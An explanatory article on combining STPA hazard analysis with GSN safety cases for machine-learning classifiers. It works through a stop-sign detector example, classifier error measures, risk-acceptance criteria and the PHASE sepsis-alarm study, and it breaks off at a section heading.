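# Arguing that a deployed machine-learning classifier is safe, using STPA hazard analysis

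## What hazard analysis, safety cases and classifiers are

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Hazard analysis is working out in advance how a system could injure people or destroy something they value, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method of doing it. Safety cases and hazard analysis come from industries such as aviation and offshore oil, where accidents can kill people. Engineers now apply them to systems that contain a classifier, a trained machine-learning model that assigns an input, such as an image or a patient record, to one of several classes.

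### Scores, thresholds and errors

A stop-sign detector in an automated vehicle is a simple classifier. A camera supplies an image, and the model returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The driving software treats the image as containing a stop sign if the score is at or above a threshold chosen by a person. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) point out in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, that a score of 0.6 is positive if the threshold is 0.5 and negative if it is 0.7, even though the model and the image are the same. A score of 0.6 can be read as a 60% chance of a sign only if someone has checked that the scores match real frequencies, a property statisticians call calibration.

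The detector can go wrong in two ways. A false negative is a real stop sign that it misses, and a false positive is an alarm where there is no sign. Lowering the threshold trades the first kind of error for the second. Several standard measures follow from counting them:

- Sensitivity is the share of real signs that the detector finds.
- Specificity is the share of sign-free images that it correctly passes over.
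- Precision is the share of its alarms that are real.
- Accuracy is the share of all images, with or without signs, that it gets right.

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to understand and the worst guide to safety. Suppose two classifiers and a third "detector" that never reports a sign are tested on the same 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a stop sign.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Never reports a sign |
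|---|---|---|---|
| Signs found | 50 | 95 | 0 |
| Signs missed | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 | 0 |
| Sign-free images passed over | 9,850 | 9,805 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | undefined |

All three classifiers are 99% accurate, but A misses ten times as many signs as B, and the one in the third column never detects a sign. Precision does not distinguish A from B either.

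Accuracy counts every error equally. If a miss does *r* times the harm of a false alarm, classifier A's errors do 50*r* + 50 units of harm and classifier B's do 5*r* + 95, and these totals are equal only when *r* is 1. False alarms on the road can also do harm, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind, but almost everyone would say that driving through a stop sign is worse. If a miss is nine times as bad, A's total is 500 and B's is 140.

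*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to choose advanced surgery over a conservative operation. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets the right one. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model at this threshold missed 20 cancers and raised 164 false alarms. Its accuracy was only 79%, but most of its errors were false alarms, which doctors accept when they use a low threshold. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5%, which accepts up to 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, which accepts up to 1.5. No dataset can settle which threshold is right, because the choice depends on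 how bad each outcome is.

A classifier for a rare condition can be accurate even when most of its alarms are false. Klontzas and colleagues describe a cleared product for spotting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a hospital where 3% of patients have the condition, it is still 95% accurate, yet 63% of its alarms are false. They recommend the F1 score, an average of precision and sensitivity, for such settings. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 measures and found that only F1 failed both of their tests for a useful measure, partly because it ignores cases correctly classified as negative. For a safety argument, Van Calster and colleagues have the stronger case. F1 is higher for classifier B than for classifier A (0.66 against 0.50), but it includes no explicit judgement of how much harm a miss does, and a safety argument has to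 defend that judgement.

Current models also often perform much better on one class than on the other. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports how well several AI models could label moments in a robot's handling task as failures or non-failures. RoboBrain2.5 labeled every non-failure correctly but caught only 1.6% of the failures. GPT-5.5 was much more balanced, correctly labeling 91% of non-failures and 53% of failures.

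Even the right ratio of misses to false alarms doesn't account for where the misses happen. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that, at high speed, perception failures on the open road reduced the vehicle's overall safety more than equally probable failures at intersections. One response is to include the situation in the metric. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines each object's relevance to a possible collision with the time taken to detect it, in a single score from 0 to 1. The user still has to judge harm when choosing the weights, and doing that well requires looking at the whole vehicle and the road it is on.

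### Accidents without a broken part

Traditional hazard analysis looks for ways a system's parts can fail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the components one at a time and ask how each could fail and what would follow. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In their handbook on STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that such methods rest on assumptions that used to be roughly true: components act independently, they behave the same in isolation as in the assembled system, and their failures are random enough to have probabilities. These assumptions suit pumps and relays but suit software poorly, because a program built to a mistaken requirement will carry out the mistake every time.

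Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) is a model of how accidents happen that treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which represents the process it controls, and chooses its next command based on that model. An accident can happen when the process model is wrong or a command is wrong for the situation, even if every part works as designed.

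Two landings described in the handbook show how. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut off its descent engines when sensors in its legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced a false touchdown signal, which engineers expected but had not written into the software requirements, so the software shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software, which blocks reverse thrust in the air, therefore blocked it on the runway. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust to engage as usual, applied high engine power and accelerated into a highway embankment.

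Both programs had to decide whether the craft was on the ground. In classifier terms, the first accident began with a false positive and the second with a false negative, and replacing a worn part would not have prevented either.

For example, a stop-sign detector whose specification calls for 95% sensitivity can meet it while missing five signs in every hundred. When it misses one, the driving software's process model contains no stop sign, and continuing at speed is the correct command for a road without one. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a similar case with speed-limit signs. When the classifier misread a sign and the vehicle was exceeding the true limit, the system still reported a fully safe state. With an added component that estimated whether to trust the classifier, the system responded cautiously.

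Fault trees are still a good tool for failures such as a leaking brake line. An analyst can add a missed sign to the tree and give it a probability, but that probability changes with the weather, the threshold and the stretch of road. A fault tree is also unlikely to reveal that the detector was right but half a second late, or that the braking software discarded a correct detection.

STPA is the hazard analysis built on STAMP. It has four steps:

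1. Analysts define the losses, meaning outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as death or injury, and the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that lead to a loss in some surrounding conditions.
2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up.
3. They examine each command for unsafe control actions: the contexts in which giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong length of time leads to a hazard.
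4. They write loss scenarios, which are accounts of the causes that could produce an unsafe control action or a hazard, and use them to set safety requirements.

Some papers count the steps differently. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems trained by trial and error, makes writing the requirements a fifth step.

Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison made with traditional hazard analyses, STPA found all the accident causes that those analyses found and many more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because they are describing their own method. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) used STPA on two machine-learning systems and favour it, but they add in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* that its results depend much more on which experts take part than those of a conventional analysis do. The case for STPA here rests on the narrower and more easily accepted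 claim that it covers interactions that a parts list does not contain.

### The safety case and its notation

Hazard analysis finds hazards, and a safety case is meant to convince somebody else that they are under control. The safety case developed in Britain, mostly in response to accidents. The 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act, according to *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* in Nuclear Engineering International. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the safety case itself to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, and its wider adoption to the industrial accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that the law should require operators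 to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

Such a rule requires the plant's operator to explain why this installation, used in this way, is safe enough. Completing a regulator's checklist is no longer sufficient. Likewise, a claim that a stop-sign detector is safe can be assessed only if it specifies the vehicle, the kinds of road and the maximum speed.

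Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing long arguments, which are hard to check in prose. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body. The notation has six main elements.

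| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Missed signs do not create an unacceptable risk of collision |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that joins a goal to the goals beneath it | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Results of the night-time track tests |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Scope or background information | City streets, up to 50 km/h |
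| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | The list of hazards is complete |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for a claim or a step | An industry standard permits this form of argument |

Two kinds of arrow connect them. A solid-headed arrow means "supported by" and runs from a goal to its sub-goals or evidence. A hollow-headed arrow means "in the context of" and attaches the background. The arrows must not form loops, so no claim can support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks an argument that the author has yet to develop.

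The GSN standard warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth, though the diagram does let a reviewer point to specific parts of the argument. Safety cases also have critics, including Haddon-Cave (2017), who said that the one for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft "missed obvious risks".

### Why people joined the two for machine learning

Much of the safety argument depends on the assumption in the table that the list of hazards is complete. GSN has an oval for stating this assumption but no procedure for making it true. STPA provides a procedure for finding hazards, though it has no format for arguing that the resulting system is safe enough. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, combine the two by using the products of each STPA step as context for the claims. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in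 Safety Cases*, had already proposed an argument pattern that draws on fault trees, FMEA and STPA together, so STPA can be used alongside the older methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes the stronger claim that high assurance is impossible without a systematic method of finding hazards. That seems right, though a systematic search can still miss some.

Machine learning widens the gap. With ordinary software, a reviewer can compare the code with a written specification. Nobody writes down the rules a detector uses to recognise a stop sign. The model learns them from examples, so developers measure how often it is right instead. Jatho and colleagues see the same habit across the field, where people assess the component and then hope that the assessment is informative about the system.

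One of the two cases Jatho and colleagues analyzed is the machine-learning scores that most American states use to warn doctors and pharmacists that a patient may misuse prescription drugs. The states want fewer overdose deaths, but Jatho and colleagues found that the score is designed to predict the diversion of drugs to illegal or unprescribed use, on the assumption that less diversion saves lives. They concluded that the system could instead increase overdose deaths. Making the score more accurate would not help with that, because it would still predict diversion rather than overdose deaths.

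Researchers were also working on safety arguments for machine learning. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) set out a GSN safety case for systems that use neural networks, and a York group developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites work that uses STAMP and STPA to assure vehicles that can drive themselves without a human on standby.

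Using hazard analysis and safety cases together for classifiers is still a young practice. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often road vehicles. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, although a vehicle may miss a stop sign because of a problem in the training images that analysing the vehicle in operation would not reveal. All 31 produced safety requirements. Four also produced test cases and another four produced new system designs, but the survey does not list a safety argument as a product of any of them.

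## Setting the losses and drawing the control structure

Analysts can complete the first two steps of STPA, listing losses and hazards and drawing the control structure, without a trained model. Every later result traces back to the list of losses, so a loss missing from that list will have no safety requirement and no claim in the safety case.

### Wording losses and hazards

In Leveson and Thomas's method, analysts start by asking what each group of stakeholders values, then turn each answer into a loss. A loss should not name a component or a cause, so analysts would write "injury to people" rather than "injury from a missed sign". If they deliberately leave something out, such as passengers' privacy, they should record the omission.

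A hazard has three parts: the system, the condition to prevent, and a link to the losses it can lead to. For a vehicle with a stop-sign detector, a short list might be:

- L1: Death or injury of people inside or outside the vehicle
- L2: Damage to the vehicle or other property
- L3: Failure to deliver passengers or goods
- H1: Vehicle enters a stop-controlled junction without first stopping [L1, L2]
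- H2: Vehicle brakes hard in moving traffic with nothing to stop for [L1, L2, L3]
- H3: Vehicle pulls away from the stop line into the path of other road users [L1, L2]

H1 is a hazard even though driving into an empty junction without stopping hurts nobody, because the test is whether a loss would follow in the worst surroundings, such as when a cyclist is crossing. A hazard must also be a state the system can avoid while still doing its job. "Vehicle is moving" fails this test, although it can lead to an injury, because a vehicle has to move to be useful. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. They suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten.

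The statement "the model misclassifies a stop sign", which a machine-learning engineer might write instead, describes one possible cause of H1 and is a poor starting point. A vehicle with a good map may stop despite the error, and a vehicle can also run a sign it has recognised correctly.

Tesla's cars did the latter by design. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a function called "rolling stop", which let cars pass through all-way-stop junctions, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It worked only if the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and if several other conditions held. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no collisions. H1 describes this behaviour almost word for word, but an analysis that began with misclassified signs would have had no reason to examine it. The American road-safety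 regulator, NHTSA (2022), also described the defect in terms of what the vehicle might do, which was to travel through the junction "without first coming to a stop".

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the vehicle must come to a complete stop before it enters a stop-controlled junction." A second kind of constraint applies if the first is violated. A vehicle that crosses the line without stopping must detect this and act to prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as a second camera or a better model, because choosing one this early can rule out better ones.

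Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas include whatever the designers have some control over. In their example, a nuclear plant's engineers can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city. For the stop-sign vehicle, the camera, software and brakes belong inside the boundary, while the weather, other drivers and the branch that hides a sign belong outside. The people who choose the training images and the detection threshold should also be inside, although most of the studies that Qi and colleagues surveyed left development out. A boundary around the model alone would be too narrow, because it would exclude the vehicle that enters the junction.

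### How much risk to accept

The main claim of a safety case is that the system is acceptably safe, so it has to define how much remaining risk is tolerable, which STPA does not do. ISO 21448, the international standard for vehicle functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, lists four principles for accepting risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out the data required for each one.

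| Principle | What it requires | What developers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good (often GAMAB, from the French) | Overall risk no higher than that of existing systems | The record or acceptance criteria of comparable systems |
| Positive risk balance | Less harm with the system than without it | How much risk the system removes |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Further reductions would not be practicable | Which further measures are feasible |
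| Minimum endogenous mortality | Little added to the lowest death rate of any age group | Death statistics for the population |

To compare risks, developers need an estimate of them. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one that adds up all the scenarios in the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work:

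risk = sum over scenarios of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

Total harm can fall while one group of road users faces more of it. Suppose that, over the same number of junction crossings, human drivers do 10 units of harm to people in cars and 4 to pedestrians and cyclists, while the automated vehicle does 5 and 6. Total harm falls from 14 to 11, so the vehicle has a positive risk balance, yet pedestrians and cyclists face 50% more harm. The draft safety principles in the British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) would count against this vehicle because they include avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined two older regulations, one UN and one EU, that take human driving as the baseline, and found it unclear how developers should handle anything beyond net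 accident statistics.

The choice of human driver for comparison matters too. The British law commissions considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. The government proposes the first, pointing out that it is stricter than the average, which includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported that standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. UN News (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, and that they similarly require a vehicle to match or exceed a competent human driver. The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation for notification on 28 July, which began a six-month period for objections.

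The British government decided against a numerical target. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results, and accident figures become available only after a vehicle is on the road. The consultation cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles, but a developer applying for its first permit has far less driving data.

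*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) avoids this problem by separating global criteria, which need data from vehicles in operation, from criteria for particular scenarios. For the stop-sign vehicle, a sensible criterion before launch is that in each type of junction scenario, it poses no more risk to any group of road users than a careful and competent driver would. The developer should also make any further risk reduction that is reasonably practicable, because matching a human driver doesn't justify leaving out an easy fix. The developer can compare the vehicle's overall safety with that of human drivers once it has driven enough miles.

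### A rating that leaves perception out

Carmakers usually rate hazards by risk to decide how much safety work each one needs. Under ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics, engineers rate a hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is hardest to control). The standard's table amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A, and each further point raises the level by one, up to D at 10. A total of 6 or less gives "QM", for quality management, which carries no ASIL requirements.

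*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) works through a failure of a hands-off driving feature, which steers the car on motorways while the driver remains responsible. A perception component judges whether the car is on a suitable road. It can mistake an ordinary road running close to a motorway for the motorway itself and offer the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

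The engineers rated this event S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), E2 (low probability) and C2 (normally controllable). These add up to 6, which is QM. The engineers reasoned that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. But the driver's information about whether the road was suitable came from the component that got it wrong. The rating is also fragile, because putting either exposure or controllability one class higher would have made it ASIL A.

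ISO 21448 gives a different result for the same severity and controllability. Because both are above zero, engineers must assess the residual risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that this risk is too high, and derive a requirement that the car check its location with several kinds of sensor. Their example therefore doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show that a team that drops every QM component before looking for hazards can drop one that causes a hazard.

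The same could happen with stop signs. If the detector only displayed signs to a human driver, engineers might well rate a missed sign as easy to control, even though the model could be identical to the one in a driverless car. STPA has no such screening step at the start. Analysts work down from H1 and keep anything that can contribute to it. A supervising driver is a safeguard, and Leveson and Thomas advise against leaving out an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists.

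### The stop-sign vehicle as a control structure

The running example is based on the vehicle in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI. A camera sends images to a pre-processing stage, which evens out the light, removes noise and resizes the images. It can also reject an image that is too dark or noisy or shows signs of a damaged camera, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. The detector then draws boxes around objects and assigns each box a class, such as "stop sign". An object database combines these results with information from other sources and tracks where the objects are. The decision component uses the database to choose what the vehicle does, and the brakes and other actuators carry it out.

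That account follows the data, whereas a control structure shows authority by placing each controller above what it controls. The structure for this vehicle also needs to include the people who can change or withdraw the vehicle.

| Controller | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | To the vehicle's software: set the detection threshold, release an update, disable a function | Test results, driving logs and incident reports |
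| Fleet operator | To the vehicle: start a trip, keep to certain roads or weather, return to base | Location, faults and safe-state stops |
| Decision component | To the brake controller: brake, hold, release | Signs and road users from the object database, image rejections from pre-processing, vehicle speed |
| Brake controller | To the brakes: raise or lower the pressure | Brake pressure and wheel speed |

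The development team and the operator also exchange information, such as known weaknesses of the detector, but neither commands the other, so a drawing would show this exchange as a horizontal arrow. Leveson and Thomas leave individual sensors out of a first drawing to keep it simple. When the safety case is about a classifier, it makes more sense for the first drawing to show the whole path from the camera through pre-processing, the detector and the object database to the decision component. All of this path is feedback, and the detector does not command anything.

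An arrow in a control structure means only that there is a way to send the command or feedback. The message may still fail to arrive, be false, or be disobeyed.

To check whether a controller has the feedback it needs, analysts start from its responsibilities. The decision component has to stop the vehicle before the line, so its process model must include the fact that a stop sign applies to this lane, the distance to the line, and the vehicle's speed. Speed comes from the wheels, and the other two come mostly from the object database.

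If the database contains no stop sign, there may be no sign on the road, or the camera may be unable to see it. The decision component therefore needs a separate signal that the camera's view is good enough. Image rejections provide part of that signal. They catch darkness and dead pixels, but a sharp image of a sign half covered by leaves will pass. The database can also lose a sign the detector has found, because its capacity is limited and it has to merge or discard objects.

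Misplacing a sign can cause a hazard, as can missing one or detecting one that isn't there. If the database assigns a sign on a motorway exit to the main carriageway, the vehicle may brake hard in fast traffic (H2). Missing a sign in one frame is less serious than missing it altogether, because each sign appears in many frames as the vehicle approaches. The numerical requirements for the detector have to allow for this.

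The development team has a similar gap in its feedback. When the detector misses a sign and nothing happens, the driving log shows an ordinary trip through a junction. Unless someone compares the logs with a map or the original video, the team will hear about missed signs mainly from accidents and complaints.

### Three places for a classifier

The stop-sign detector provides feedback to a controller, the decision component. In the third step of STPA, analysts examine commands, so they will not examine the detector directly. They will find that the decision component can fail to brake at a stop sign, and in the fourth step they will identify a missed detection as one of the causes. The detector's requirements therefore depend on what the decision component needs to know and by when.

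When a classifier advises a person, its output is still feedback, but the controller is now someone with other information and an opinion of the classifier. If the classifier raises alarms for a doctor, for example, analysts need to consider what the doctor believes about both the patient and the alarm. A doctor who trusts the alarm too much may treat a patient needlessly after a false alarm, and one who trusts it too little may ignore a real one. Analysts need experiments with users, such as those on skin-lesion diagnosis, to find out how people act on such advice.

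Finally, a classifier can itself be a controller. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that deletes outliers from the data used to build a criminal-justice model. Deleting a record is a command, so the analysts ask directly how the classifier could delete too many records, miss some, or run before anyone has dealt with missing values. The classifier's threshold is part of the controller's decision rule, so the people who set it are choosing what the system does.

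It is not always obvious whether a classifier is a controller. Causing another component to react does not make it one. For example, a high temperature reading may cause a program to turn on a fan, but the thermometer does not control the program. To identify a controller, Leveson and Thomas look for authority, a goal, and supervision of whatever is below it. They add that mistakes about who controls whom usually do little damage, because if analysts wrongly draw a command as feedback, the fourth step will still identify its absence as missing feedback. This is reassuring about the list of causes but less so about responsibility, because a person who may overrule a classifier is a safeguard, unlike one who must obey it.

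### The PHASE study and the sepsis alarm

Rismani and colleagues faced this question when they applied STPA to three systems. The first was an alarm for sepsis in preterm infants, based on linear regression. The second was an insulin pump that would set doses using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The third was text-to-image models used by artists to make storyboards. They turned their findings into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

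The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. She drew on a published article and conversations with the developers for the sepsis alarm, regular meetings with two reinforcement-learning researchers for the pump, and eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the text-to-image models. Each part of the text-to-image analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

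Late-onset sepsis is an infection that infants pick up after their first week. It resembles other newborn conditions, and laboratory tests show it clearly only once it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often give antibiotics on suspicion, and these have side effects. A Dutch hospital developed the alarm to warn doctors before they would otherwise suspect the disease. At the time of the study, the alarm ran in "shadow mode", making predictions that doctors did not use, so the analysis of its clinical use is based on a simulation.

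The sepsis case study lists five losses: life or health, time, reputation, patient privacy, and quality. One of the main reasons for linking hazards to losses is to decide which hazard to deal with first. Loss of quality is too broad to help with this, because all 13 hazards lead to it.

Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries, each with its own control structure:

- **Data collection and processing.** One hazard is a training set with features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model that relies on them could do well in tests and still give no early warning.
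- **Model development and evaluation.** Hazards include a model that doctors cannot interpret and an evaluation that misses poor performance.
- **Clinical use.** The doctor may misunderstand the alarm, prescribe antibiotics to an infant without sepsis, or diagnose the disease too late.

A doctor who misunderstands the alarm is a cause rather than a hazard under the rules in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, like their example of a distracted operator. "An infant with sepsis goes untreated" would be a better hazard, because it also covers a doctor who understands the alarm but cannot get a blood test in time. The three boundaries are an improvement, though, because they include the people who choose the data, and the links between the diagrams let analysts trace a bad choice of feature through to a sick infant.

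The study has two control diagrams for clinical use. The model, its threshold and its accuracy can be the same in both. In the first, doctors may use the alarm or ignore it. The doctor is at the top and gives two commands, ordering a blood culture and prescribing treatment, while the alarm is feedback. In the second, the hospital requires doctors to follow the alarm, so the alarm moves above the doctor and becomes a third command.

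Rismani and colleagues found 12 unsafe control actions (UCAs) across the three commands. The doctor can order a test too late or unnecessarily, treat the wrong infant, or fail to treat one who needs it. The alarm can fail to sound, sound falsely, sound late, or sound so often that doctors stop responding. Excessive alarms are hard to see in a test that scores one prediction at a time.

From all three cases, they describe three kinds of UCA:

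- **Functional:** a controller malfunctions, as when the insulin pump does not release the required dose.
- **Poor design or misuse:** a developer sets the wrong threshold for a filter that blocks harmful images, or selects the wrong clinical variables.
- **Communication and coordination:** developers receive incomplete safety requirements, or receive them too late to act on before the release date.

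These categories sort UCAs by where they come from, whereas STPA's usual four sort them by what is wrong with the command. Analysts can use both. The third PHASE category is a useful prompt for engineers who would otherwise look only at the machine. In the text-to-image case, many of the 22 UCAs in data processing involved poor coordination between the team that set the safety requirements and the team that built the product.

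PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario to those involving missing feedback, mistaken beliefs and technical faults. In the added type, losses come from what Rismani and colleagues call "emerging and evolving system capabilities". Retraining, an update or a wider range of uses can change what a system does faster than people adapt the safeguards. For instance, the insulin program might keep adjusting its dosing policy while a patient depends on it.

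This class of scenario can occur without any change to a model, so they go too far in calling it unique to AI. Tesla introduced its rolling stop, which let cars enter junctions without stopping, through an ordinary software update that did not require any model to learn anything new. Similarly, if the hospital made the sepsis alarm compulsory, it would have a new controller and would need a new control structure, even though the model had not changed. Machine learning does make such changes more frequent and harder to predict, so the analysis should still include the scenario.

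## Finding unsafe control actions and their causes

After drawing the control structure, analysts look for unsafe control actions (UCAs), the third step of STPA. For the stop-sign vehicle, the obvious command to examine first is braking.

### Writing an unsafe control action

A well-formed UCA has five parts. The most important one for this vehicle is "Decision component does not provide the brake command while the vehicle is approaching a stop line that applies to its lane [H1]", which breaks down as follows:

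- Source: the decision component
- Type: does not provide
- Control action: the brake command
- Context: while the vehicle is approaching a stop line that applies to its lane
- Link to a hazard: H1, entering a stop-controlled junction without first stopping

Whether braking is safe depends on the context, so an unsafe control action (UCA) has to specify that context. The context has to be the true state of the world, regardless of what the software has recorded. "Decision component does not brake because the object database contains no sign" mixes the UCA with one of its causes, and an analyst who writes it that way may not look for the others. "Decision component does not brake, resulting in a collision" gives an outcome instead of a context, so it doesn't specify when the vehicle should have braked.

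A command can be unsafe in four ways, and analysts check each of them.

| Type | UCAs for the brake command |
|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: Decision component does not provide the brake command while the vehicle is approaching a stop line that applies to its lane [H1] |
| Provided | UCA-2: Decision component provides a hard brake command while the vehicle is in moving traffic with nothing to stop for [H2] |
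| | UCA-3: Decision component provides the brake command with too little force while the vehicle is approaching a stop line that applies to its lane [H1] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-4: Decision component provides the brake command after the vehicle has passed the last point from which it can stop before the line [H1] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-5: Decision component stops providing the brake command before the vehicle has come to rest at the line [H1] |
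| | UCA-6: Decision component keeps providing the brake command after the vehicle has stopped and the way is clear [no hazard listed] |

UCA-5 is Tesla's rolling stop. UCA-6 doesn't fit any of the three listed hazards, which usually means a hazard is missing. A car that stands in a traffic lane for no reason may cause a crash behind it, so the analysts should add H4: "Vehicle stands in a traffic lane with nothing to wait for [L1, L2, L3]". The hold and release commands need their own tables. H3, pulling away into the path of others, will come mainly from releasing the brakes while someone is crossing.

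STPA's developers describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete. This claim covers the ways a command can be wrong, but analysts still have to think of the contexts. For example, a temporary stop sign held by a road worker will be missing from the table if nobody thinks of it.

### The same error in different contexts

Whether a missed sign matters depends on the driving situation. If the sign faces a side road, missing it is harmless. If the vehicle is following a car that stops at the line, the miss does no harm until that car drives off, and then it can lead to UCA-1. With no car in front, the miss can lead directly to UCA-1. The effect of a false alarm also depends on the situation. A detector may mistake a picture on the back of a van for a real stop sign, which does not matter in a car park but could cause a crash on a fast road with a lorry close behind.

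*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception in automated driving, defines a "hazardous misperception pattern" as a driving scenario in which the vehicle could behave dangerously, paired with a sequence of misperceived frames that would make it do so.

We can estimate how long the sequence might have to be. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), can brake at 7 m/s², and starts braking half a second after the camera captures an image. It covers 6.9 metres in that half second and another 13.8 metres while braking (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). The detector therefore has to find the sign at least 20.7 metres before the line.

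If the sign becomes legible at 80 metres and the camera takes ten images a second, the detector gets about 43 chances to detect it in time. Missing the first 20 does no harm, because the vehicle still has 52 metres left. If the detector misses all 43 and labels the next image correctly, the vehicle brakes too late and crosses the line, which is UCA-4. A test that scores images one at a time would count that last label as a success.

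The deadline also depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the label has to arrive 31 metres before the line, even though the model and the sign are the same.

### From an unsafe action to its causes

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios for each UCA. UCA-1, the missing brake command, has several quite different ones.

The decision component may have a wrong process model. For example, the detector finds the stop sign, but the object database assigns it to the side road, so the process model has no stop sign for this lane. Feedback may also be missing or late. If a branch covers half the sign, the detector may give it a score of 0.4, below the 0.5 threshold, and send nothing to the database. A correct detection may arrive late because it waits in a queue while the software processes a crowded street scene.

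The decision rule itself may be at fault. Suppose engineers tried to prevent false alarms by making the vehicle ignore any sign that is not on its map. It would then drive past a sign that the council put up last week, even though the detector and the database were both right.

Finally, H1 can occur without UCA-1. The decision component may send the brake command, but the vehicle may still not stop because another function has sent the brakes a conflicting command or because the road is icy.

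Each of these describes how several factors combine. "Sign obscured" alone would be a poor entry, because an obscured sign leads to UCA-1 only if the map doesn't show the sign either. Analysts who list factors one by one tend to miss such combinations, and FMEA has the same weakness because it examines components one at a time.

### Thomas's procedure for generating scenarios

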